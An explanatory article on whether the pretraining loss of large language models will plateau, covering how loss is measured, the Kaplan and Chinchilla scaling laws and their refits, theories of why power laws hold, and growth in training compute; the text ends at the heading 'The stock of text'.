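# Will the training loss of large AI models plateau, or could further training lead to superintelligence? The evidence from scaling laws

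## What pretraining loss measures, and what a plateau would be

ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems begin as large language models, which are computer programs that predict text. In a stage called pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of writing and computer code through a model and adjust it until it predicts well, at each point, what comes next. The pretraining loss is the average error of these predictions. It has fallen over the years as developers have used larger models, more text and more computing power, and the finished systems have become more capable over the same period. Pretraining loss came to wider public attention in November 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the losses of its own models. OpenAI proposed that developers use such figures to set limits that they would not cross until they could monitor their systems better.

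Researchers disagree about where the falling loss leads. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, says that scaling language models will not by itself produce human-level AI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the age of scaling has given way to a new age of research. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes both. According to *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues from the scaling curves that returns are so poor that progress will soon stall, unless AI systems speed up research or someone finds a new way to scale. Others think the same optimisation could take systems far beyond human ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects in *An Alien Mind* (2026) to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI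 Safety Limits*, he also warns that AI-driven research could set off a surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Such a surge could begin runaway capability gains, in which AI systems help make better AI systems at an increasing rate, possibly ending in superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, though a loss that keeps falling need not lead to superintelligence.

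### Predicting the next token

Before a model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, often around 100,000 long. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token on the list. *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn* uses the example of a barely trained model that is given "The sky is" and assigns "blue" a probability of 0.001 per cent. Training then changes the model so that it would assign "blue" a higher probability there.

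Training uses gradient descent. For each batch of text, a computer calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each of the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, would reduce the error, and adjusts them all accordingly. It repeats this over all the training text, which for a large model is trillions of tokens.

Developers measure the loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training, because a model could score well on its training text by memorising it. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Academic groups tend to use public mixtures of text. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for instance, measures the loss on 18,523 documents from web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit, Wikipedia and program code. Copies of a private text are less likely to slip into the training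 data, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

The loss is the average, over all tokens of the held-out text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

where N is the number of tokens. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost rises without limit as the probability approaches zero. Suppose the held-out text reads "She put the kettle on and made tea", and consider only the last four tokens. The probabilities here are invented.

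| Actual next token | Probability from the model | Minus its natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| on | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| and | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| made | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| tea | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The four logarithms add up to 3.324, and their average, 0.831, is the loss. The perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 2.30, which means the model did as well on these tokens as a predictor choosing among 2.3 equally likely candidates at each step. More than two thirds of the total comes from the single token "made". If further training doubled the probability of "made" to 0.20, the loss would fall by 0.173, to 0.658, whereas complete certainty about "on" would lower it by only 0.026. Over a long text, a large improvement on a few tokens can barely change the average. A model that doubles its probability on one token in a hundred, and changes nowhere else, lowers its loss by just 0.007.

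*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the figures on OpenAI's chart are log-perplexities, which are the same thing as the loss, though press reports often call them perplexities. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which Pachocki published the chart, gives GPT-4 a log-perplexity of about 0.91. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, or a typical probability of 40 per cent for the correct token.

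Pachocki also calls a pretrained model a compressor, because information theory shows that a coding scheme built on the model's predictions can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. The phrase "on and made tea", with the spaces before its words, takes 16 bytes, or 128 bits, in an ordinary text file. A coding scheme using the probabilities in the table would store it in about 4.8 bits. Better prediction therefore means shorter files, which is why Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

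### Why two losses are seldom comparable

Because the loss is an average per token, it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. *MDL-Calibrated Significance-Gain Pair Encoding* (2026) explains that changing the segmentation changes the units to which the probabilities refer. The four probabilities in the table multiply to 0.036, the probability of the whole phrase. Suppose a second model gives the phrase the same probability, but its tokenizer splits it into six tokens. The total loss is still 3.324, but the average per token falls from 0.831 to 0.554, even though the second model predicts the phrase no better than the first.

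Bits per byte removes this distortion by dividing by something that the tokenizer cannot alter, the number of bytes in the original text. *Byte Language Models* gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss ÷ ln 2

Both models then score 0.30. Some researchers prefer closely related measures, such as bits per character or the byte-level perplexity in *zip2zip* (2025).

Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) argues that the tokenizer affects both the number of tokens per byte and the number of bits the model needs for each token. For example, consider a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over its vocabulary. It needs 8 bits per byte with 256 possible tokens of one byte each, but only about 4.2 with 100,000 tokens that average four bytes each. Bits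 per byte is therefore a fair way to compare complete systems, tokenizer and model together, but it does not isolate what the model has learned.

Converting units does not make losses comparable when they were measured on different texts. Program code is full of repetition and fixed syntax, so a model tested on code can score a lower loss than an equally capable model tested on poetry. Two companies have published loss curves, and Kaplan advises readers to compare only the curves' shapes, since each company measures on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Microsoft made a direct comparison by testing its MAI-2 Base model, with OpenAI's permission, on OpenAI's evaluation text with the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, places in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6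 Sol (quoted in thezvi's newsletter, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

### The floor

No predictor can bring the loss on real text to zero, because some of the text is unpredictable. In a transcript of fair coin tosses that begins "Toss 1: heads. Toss 2: tails.", a good model soon predicts the numbering and punctuation with near certainty, so those tokens add almost nothing to the loss. For the outcome of each toss, the best possible prediction is a probability of one half for each side, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, however large the model is. More confident predictions give a higher average loss. A model that always gives "heads" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 when the toss is heads and 2.303 when it is tails, an average of 1.204. If one token in five is the outcome of a toss, the lowest average loss per token that any predictor can reach on the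 transcript is 0.139.

Researchers call this minimum the irreducible loss, or the floor, and they call the loss above it the reducible loss. Ordinary writing has its own equivalents of coin tosses, such as a telephone number, the name of a minor character, or the choice between "big" and "large". Nobody knows how many of these there are, so the floor for ordinary writing is unknown. In remarks that Mint's *Explained* quotes, Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of loss as a measure.

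Because the floor is unknown, we can't tell what share of the reducible loss a given improvement removes. A fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.76 removes a fifth of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.60, but only 8 per cent if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects that, as models near the floor, progress will seem to slow while smaller gains bring larger leaps in intelligence. The arithmetic supports part of this, because a given fall removes a larger share of the remaining reducible loss when the loss is closer to the floor. But the idea that removing a larger share produces a leap in intelligence is a conjecture that only tests of ability could confirm.

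### Base models and post-training

The pretraining loss describes the base model, the model that exists after pretraining and before any further training. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is everything that comes later, including training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Raschka says that, roughly, pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training makes it accessible. OpenAI likewise separates creating a predictor from later eliciting its abilities, though it grants that newer methods can blur the boundary.

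This second stage can change a system greatly without changing the loss, so a flat loss curve is compatible with rapid improvement in the systems that people use. Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, but their scores are 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Pachocki agrees that this practice, called chain-of-thought reasoning, raises capability drastically without lowering the loss.

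### Three meanings of "plateau"

People who say that pretraining has plateaued may have any of three things in mind, and each calls for different evidence.

Flattening within a run appears when a developer plots one model's held-out loss against the number of tokens it has processed. The loss drops steeply at first, as the model learns common words and grammar, and then more and more slowly. Practically every run flattens this way, so the flattening doesn't indicate a general limit. A larger model trained on more text may still reach a loss well below the level where the smaller model's loss flattened.

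Flattening with scale concerns a series of finished runs of increasing size, which the developer measures on the same held-out text to plot their final losses against the computing power each used. It can be mild or severe. In the mild case, the gains shrink as forecast by a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to many training runs. For example, if every tenfold increase in computing power removes a tenth of the reducible loss, successive runs starting from 0.500 reach 0.450, 0.405 and 0.365. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, treats this combination of predictable progress and diminishing returns as the normal condition of the field. In the severe case, the loss falls less than the formula forecast, so the last run might end at 0.400 instead of 0.365. The developer would still have to rule out a fault in that run, such as poor data or badly chosen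 settings, before concluding that the law had failed.

A stall over time occurs when a developer's best loss barely improves from one year to the next, whatever the cause. thezvi notes an example at OpenAI, where GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and the loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Such a stall can occur even if loss still improves with scale, because a developer may spend its resources elsewhere. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offered this kind of explanation during the stall: chips were scarce, and training models to reason brought comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, wrote at the time that pretraining was not dead, only on hold until the returns on reasoning diminished as well.

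The later improvement fits McGrew's account, but a chart of loss against release date cannot confirm it. Raschka reads OpenAI's chart as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, but he still asks for a version with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether loss stayed flat in some years because large runs gave disappointing results or because OpenAI did not attempt them.

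## How loss falls with model size, data and compute

The chart Raschka asks for, which plots loss against training computation, is the usual way to display a scaling law. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published the charts that made such laws a practical tool for AI developers. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, was then at Johns Hopkins University. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They used 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

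To isolate the effect of model size, they trained models of many sizes on the full collection until the loss had nearly stopped falling. To isolate the effect of data, they trained one model on portions of different sizes and stopped each run when its held-out loss ceased to improve. In both cases the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the result by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5 per cent, whether the model starts with one million parameters or one billion. The exponent for training computation was 0.050, so ten times as much computation lowered the loss by 11 per cent. Some of the trends spanned more than seven powers of ten, and the team saw no sign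 of deviation from them.

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power must divide it between a larger model and more text. Researchers measure the total in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase should go into model size. Under their rule, ten times the compute would go to a model 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this seems to contradict the exponents, because the exponent for data is larger than the one for model size. But developers largely followed the rule. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and DeepMind trained Gopher (280 billion) on about 300 billion tokens each.

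### The Chinchilla correction

Two years later, a DeepMind team reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data.

In one analysis, the team trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. Very small models do badly on a fixed budget, and so do very large ones, because a larger model sees less text. Loss plotted against size therefore forms a valley, with the best size at its lowest point. In the third analysis,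 the team fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, compared with 0.73 for Kaplan and colleagues. At 0.50, a developer with a hundred times the compute should use ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

Much of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models and relied on losses from partway through to judge shorter runs. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there. This made short runs look less effective than they were and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. The range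 of model sizes also mattered, because the best size follows a slightly curved path as compute grows. Many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* adds that the early formulas had no minimum loss, which biased their exponents.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two rules against each other at 10²¹ FLOP. The best model size was about 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 rule and about 2.9 billion under theirs. They trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of varied text. On the part made up of program code, it scored 0.337 bits per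 byte, against 0.377 for Gopher. Some of the advantage may be spurious, because Chinchilla trained on four times as much text and so is more likely to have seen some of the test material.

The correction also removed the basis for an early forecast of a plateau. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws contradicted each other at large scale. Because the amount of training text grew so slowly, the law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The two lines crossed at a loss of about 1.7 and about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and the team suggested that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. Chinchilla used nearly that much compute. But the crossing depended on the slow growth of data. When text grows as fast as model size, the laws contradict each other only at a far larger scale.

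### The formula and its constants

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs has become the standard form of a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would have on this text. A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, which would remain even after perfect training. B/D^b is the penalty for having trained on only D tokens. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) compares a model to a telescope, with the number of parameters as the width of the aperture and the amount of data as the exposure time. A wider aperture or a longer exposure brings out finer detail, and the two together give the best picture.

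The five constants are fitted to data, and the published values turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed part of DeepMind's data and found that the published formula did not fit it adequately. Their refit has a higher floor and a much larger exponent for data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had fitted the formula to C4, another collection of web text, with a and b set equal.

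| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 | 1.87 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 521 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,488 |
| a (model size) | 0.34 | 0.3478 | 0.353 |
| b (data) | 0.28 | 0.3658 | 0.353 |
| Best model size at Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion | 70 billion |

The refit resolves an inconsistency in the original paper. For Gopher's compute budget, the published formula gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, while the search for the lowest loss at each level of compute gave 67 billion. The refit constants give 72 billion, so the two methods roughly agree.

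The refit also shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. The formula attributes 0.050 of Gopher's predicted loss to limited size and 0.132 to limited data. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.081 and 0.075. The reduction in the data term is larger than the increase in the size term, so Chinchilla's predicted total loss is about 1.974, compared with 2.000 for Gopher.

Small choices in fitting can change these constants a lot. Even rounding matters. With the 2022 exponents as printed, to two decimal places, the formula gives a best size of 32 billion parameters for Gopher's budget instead of 40 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that their result depended on how heavily the fitting procedure penalised large misses. With another setting, the formula fit the small runs too closely and predicted larger ones poorly. They reported a margin of error only about 0.001 wide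 for their exponent of 0.46, yet the refit gives 0.51.

In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed scaling-law research and traced conflicting conclusions to differences in the equation, the training set-up and the optimisation method. Few people had studied how best to fit a scaling law, so in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas gathered results from 485 published models and used them to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws.

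*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper do not match the standard way of counting. For the smallest models, the published counts are 5 to 7 per cent higher than the standard method gives. If every count were too high by the same percentage, A would change slightly but the exponents would stay the same.

### What more compute buys

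Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments, so total compute is C = 6ND. For a given C, a developer can raise N only by lowering D. Making the model 1 per cent larger reduces the size penalty by a per cent, and using 1 per cent less text raises the data penalty by b per cent. At the best division these two changes cancel out:

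a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio as compute grows, which means that N^a is proportional to D^b. Combining this with C = 6ND shows that the best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)). Substituting either into its penalty gives the same result, so the whole reducible loss shrinks as

C^(−ab/(a+b))

With the refit constants, the exponent is 0.3478 × 0.3658 ÷ 0.7136, or 0.178. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third, since 10^−0.178 is 0.66. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49 times the compute. The C4 fit gives almost the same exponent, 0.176. The original constants give an exponent of 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times the compute.

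The next table applies the refit to budgets a hundredfold apart and adds the losses from the 2022 constants for comparison.

| Compute (FLOP) | Best model size | Tokens | Reducible loss | Loss, refit | Loss, 2022 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.85 billion | 20 billion | 0.736 | 2.553 | 2.600 |
| 10²² | 9.0 billion | 184 billion | 0.324 | 2.141 | 2.139 |
| 10²⁴ | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.143 | 1.960 | 1.911 |
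| 10²⁶ | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 0.063 | 1.880 | 1.799 |
| 10²⁸ | 10.8 trillion | 155 trillion | 0.028 | 1.845 | 1.744 |

These losses apply to DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's figure for GPT-4. Most of them are also extrapolations, because the largest of DeepMind's nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The row for 10²⁴ is for about 300 times that much compute, the row for 10²⁶ about 33,000 times, and the row for 10²⁸ more than three million times. The last rows also assume that developers can find enough fresh text.

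The last two columns show how uncertain this makes the forecast. At 10²² FLOP, close to the data, the two sets of constants fit the experiments about equally well and give almost the same loss. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the losses differ by 0.08. The original constants give 1.799, which is impossible under the refit because its floor is 1.817.

### Straight lines, bends and breaks

The same law can look like steady progress or like a plateau, depending on the axes. On an ordinary horizontal axis running from zero to 10²⁶ FLOP, all the rows up to 10²⁴ lie within the first hundredth of the width, where the loss falls to 1.96. Over the rest of the axis the loss falls by only 0.08, so the curve looks almost flat. As Wolfe explains in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, researchers usually use logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the value by the same factor. A power law then becomes a straight line. With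 the refit constants, the reducible loss falls by 56 per cent for every hundredfold increase in compute.

The loss forms a straight line on logarithmic axes only after the floor is subtracted. The total loss in the table falls by 16 per cent from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, then by 8 per cent and 4 per cent over the next two hundredfold steps, so its line bends towards the horizontal even though the law holds exactly. Subtracting the wrong floor has a similar effect. If the refit is correct but an analyst uses the original floor of 1.69, the calculated reducible loss shrinks to 52 per cent of its previous value over the first hundredfold step, and to 60, 70 and 82 per cent over the next three. The true figure is 44 per cent each time. When the floor is unknown, a gentle bend at the end of a curve is therefore weak evidence that the law is breaking down.

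A real break would be a lasting change in the slope of the reducible loss. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Ethan Caballero and colleagues describe such changes with a formula that joins several straight segments, on logarithmic axes, through smooth bends. If the exponent for compute dropped from 0.178 to 0.09, each tenfold increase in compute would remove 19 per cent of the reducible loss instead of 34 per cent. A developer would need several well-tuned runs beyond the bend to establish such a drop, because runs from before the bend cannot reveal it, however closely the formula fits them.

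Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) say in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* that such a breakdown has already happened, with the loss of very large models falling more slowly than the law predicts. They split the loss into three parts. One, which they call error-entropy, depends only on how the model ranks the correct token among the candidates, not on the probability it gives that token. Across 32 models, only this part reliably followed a power law. It also made up a smaller share of the loss in larger models, which they think is why the law fails at scale.

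Their evidence for a breakdown is weak. They cite two papers for it, but in one of them Kaplan and colleagues expected their trends to level off eventually and saw no deviation in their data. The new measure also fits only slightly better than the ordinary loss. For all the models together, it scores 0.863 against 0.842 on Wikipedia text, where 1 is a perfect fit. Within the Pythia family, the ordinary loss fits better on C4. Pooling model families is also risky because their tokenizers and training data differ.

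### The record of extrapolation

Developers rely on these laws because a large run is too expensive to repeat, and several have published forecasts that they could check. In the best-known case, OpenAI fitted a power law to models that each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and Liu reports that it accurately predicted the finished model's performance. In the refit table, an equivalent extrapolation would mean forecasting the loss at 10²⁶ FLOP from runs no larger than 10²² FLOP.

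Meta used the same approach for Llama 3 in 2024. It ran experiments with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, and calculated from them that the best model size for a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP was 402 billion parameters. Meta trusted the law enough to build a model with 405 billion, but this isn't a very severe test of the law, because a model of quite a different size would have done almost as well. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss.

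Developers also train many models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, found that scaling laws also hold for these models. They predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens from experiments that used 300 times less compute.

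This record is good but has two weaknesses. First, companies choose which forecasts to publish, and a developer whose large run fell short of its prediction has little reason to report it. Second, total loss is easy to predict closely because most of it is irreducible. At 10²⁶ FLOP, an error of only 1 per cent in the refit's total loss would be about 0.019, which is 30 per cent of the reducible loss. A forecast can therefore seem very precise and still be badly wrong about how much a model has left to learn. Still, the published successes show that the trend did not break sharply in the ranges they covered.

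### Why the loss might follow a power law

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, and that this made it hard to know when to trust them. Several theories now exist, and each has implications for where the loss curve should end.

One family of theories starts from the fact that some things worth learning are common and most are rare. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the material as an endless list of patterns ranked by frequency, where the pattern at rank k has a frequency proportional to k^−α. Word frequencies roughly follow such a rule, known as Zipf's law. A model learns the common patterns first, so at any point it has learned roughly the first K. The reducible loss is then the combined frequency of the remaining patterns, which is proportional to K^−(α−1).

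If α = 1.5, for example, the loss is proportional to 1/√K, so the model must learn four times as many patterns to halve it. A pattern has to appear in the text before the model can learn it, and one that occurs once in a million examples takes about a million examples to find. The number of patterns the model can learn therefore grows as D^(1/α), here D^(2/3). Learning four times as many patterns takes eight times the text, so the loss falls as D^(−1/3), close to the refit's exponent for data.

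Zou and colleagues also argue that the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules are both correct, under different bottlenecks. This fits poorly with DeepMind's finding that the Kaplan rule was due in large part to an unsuitable learning-rate schedule. Zou and colleagues assume that the list never runs out, so in their theory loss keeps falling toward the floor. If the real list were finite, the power law would stop holding near the end of it, but the theory gives no way to tell how long the list is.

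*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) begins with measurements of text. The further apart two words are, the more weakly they are related, and a model needs more data to tell a weak relation from chance. More training text therefore lets a model use words further back. The noise in an estimate from D tokens shrinks as 1/√D, so if the strength of the relation falls as n^−β with distance n, the usable distance grows as D^(1/(2β)).

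The next token becomes more predictable as a model uses more of the preceding text, but with diminishing returns. If the model uses the previous n tokens, the reducible loss (the uncertainty above the floor) falls as n^−γ. Together these rules give an exponent for data of γ/(2β), with no free parameters to fit. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ at 0.325 in TinyStories, a set of short stories written by AI, and at 0.265 in Wikipedia articles. At 0.325, doubling the usable distance removes about a fifth of the reducible loss. They then trained small models on each collection, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rates.

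This is a stricter test than fitting a curve afterwards, because the prediction comes from properties of the text. It also suggests that the exponent would change, and the law might end, if words thousands of pages apart stopped being related in the way nearby words are, or stopped helping with prediction. But the experiments covered only small collections and limited distances, and did not include any limit on model size or compute.

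Liu instead looks for the cause in the models. A transformer has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another, and Liu calculates that the resulting error is inversely proportional to the model's width. The layers mostly average out one another's errors, which makes a second part of the loss inversely proportional to depth. During training, corrections weaken as predictions approach certainty, which makes a third part inversely proportional to the cube root of training time. Together these give exponents of about one third for size and data, and one sixth for compute, compared with 0.178 in the refit.

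Liu fitted a formula of this shape to about 200 of the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, with an average error of 0.4 per cent. The fitted exponent for width was 0.98, close to the predicted 1, but the exponent for depth was 1.2 ± 0.3, which is too imprecise to rule out other explanations. Most of these runs are also ones that the theory was developed to explain.

Liu draws the firmest conclusion of the three about a plateau, which is that the reducible loss will keep shrinking at any finite scale and never level off above the floor. This holds only if the three mechanisms remain the main sources of error and the training data stays good and varied enough to give accurate corrections at every step. Cagnetta and colleagues would expect the exponent to change with the text, whereas Liu expects it to change with the network's design and hardly at all with the text. Experiments that varied either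 the text or the design and held the other fixed, over a wide range of compute, could help decide between them.

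## What could flatten the curve, and what pushes it down

Liu's conclusion that the loss never levels off assumes that developers keep enlarging their models and training them for longer on good text. That takes computing power and data, though better methods can reduce how much of each is needed. If growth in these inputs slowed, a developer's best loss could level off even if the scaling law held exactly.

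### Compute

Developers have increased the training compute of frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four to six, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch breakdown of this growth for frontier models since 2018. Each year, clusters had 1.7 times as many chips, training runs lasted 1.5 times as long, and chips were 1.4 times as fast. These multiply to only about 3.6, so part of the fivefold growth remains unexplained.

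The length of training runs will probably stop growing first. If a run takes three months and runs get 50% longer each year, a run five years later takes almost two years, and a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can finish sooner. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and thinks overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Compute that now grows fivefold a year would then grow 3.3-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run across several clusters.

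The supply of chips is also limited. According to Epoch AI's figures, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of the new supply doubles every year. Developers have room to expand for now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. But a developer that starts with an eighth of the world's supply would reach all of it after three doublings of its share.

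Money sets a similar limit. In an older analysis of 45 frontier models, Epoch AI found that the cost of training grew 2.4-fold a year. Heffernan estimates that the performance a dollar buys improves by 49 per cent a year. At that rate, increasing compute fivefold a year requires spending to grow about 3.4-fold a year, so the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion today to about $430 billion in five years. Heffernan also estimates that energy efficiency improves 1.34-fold a year, so the energy needed for a run would grow about 3.7-fold a year. Fast-growing revenue has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand faster than the industry as a whole, but they also benefited from conditions that won't recur. As Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch to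 making AI chips.

Slower growth in compute would delay progress without necessarily ending it. With the refit's exponent of 0.178, fivefold annual growth in training compute removes 25 per cent of the reducible loss each year. If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, at 2.5-fold a year, the annual reduction would be 15 per cent.

### What the 2026 models took

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws, said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier of capability, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training. By comparison, Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok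 4, the largest run it knew of in mid-2026, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, suspects that Anthropic's largest models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. He uses 3 × 10²⁶ as a working figure for Claude Fable 5 and guesses that the next big pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Outside estimates like these are imprecise. After the disclosure, Nesov halved his estimate of the hardware behind the Claude Opus 4 series, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000.

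The disclosure makes Epoch's fivefold trend a poor guide to progress at the frontier, because the trend tracks the largest training runs, which may not produce the most capable models. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A shortage of chips could therefore slow the search for better methods even if the final runs stayed small.

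METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR also saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had little confidence in that forecast, and that Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Compute may have mattered more at OpenAI, which attributes the steep fall in its loss in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to Free Press Journal.

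A developer can also choose to slow down. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A long enough pause would stall progress over time, even if loss would still fall with scale.

### The stock of text

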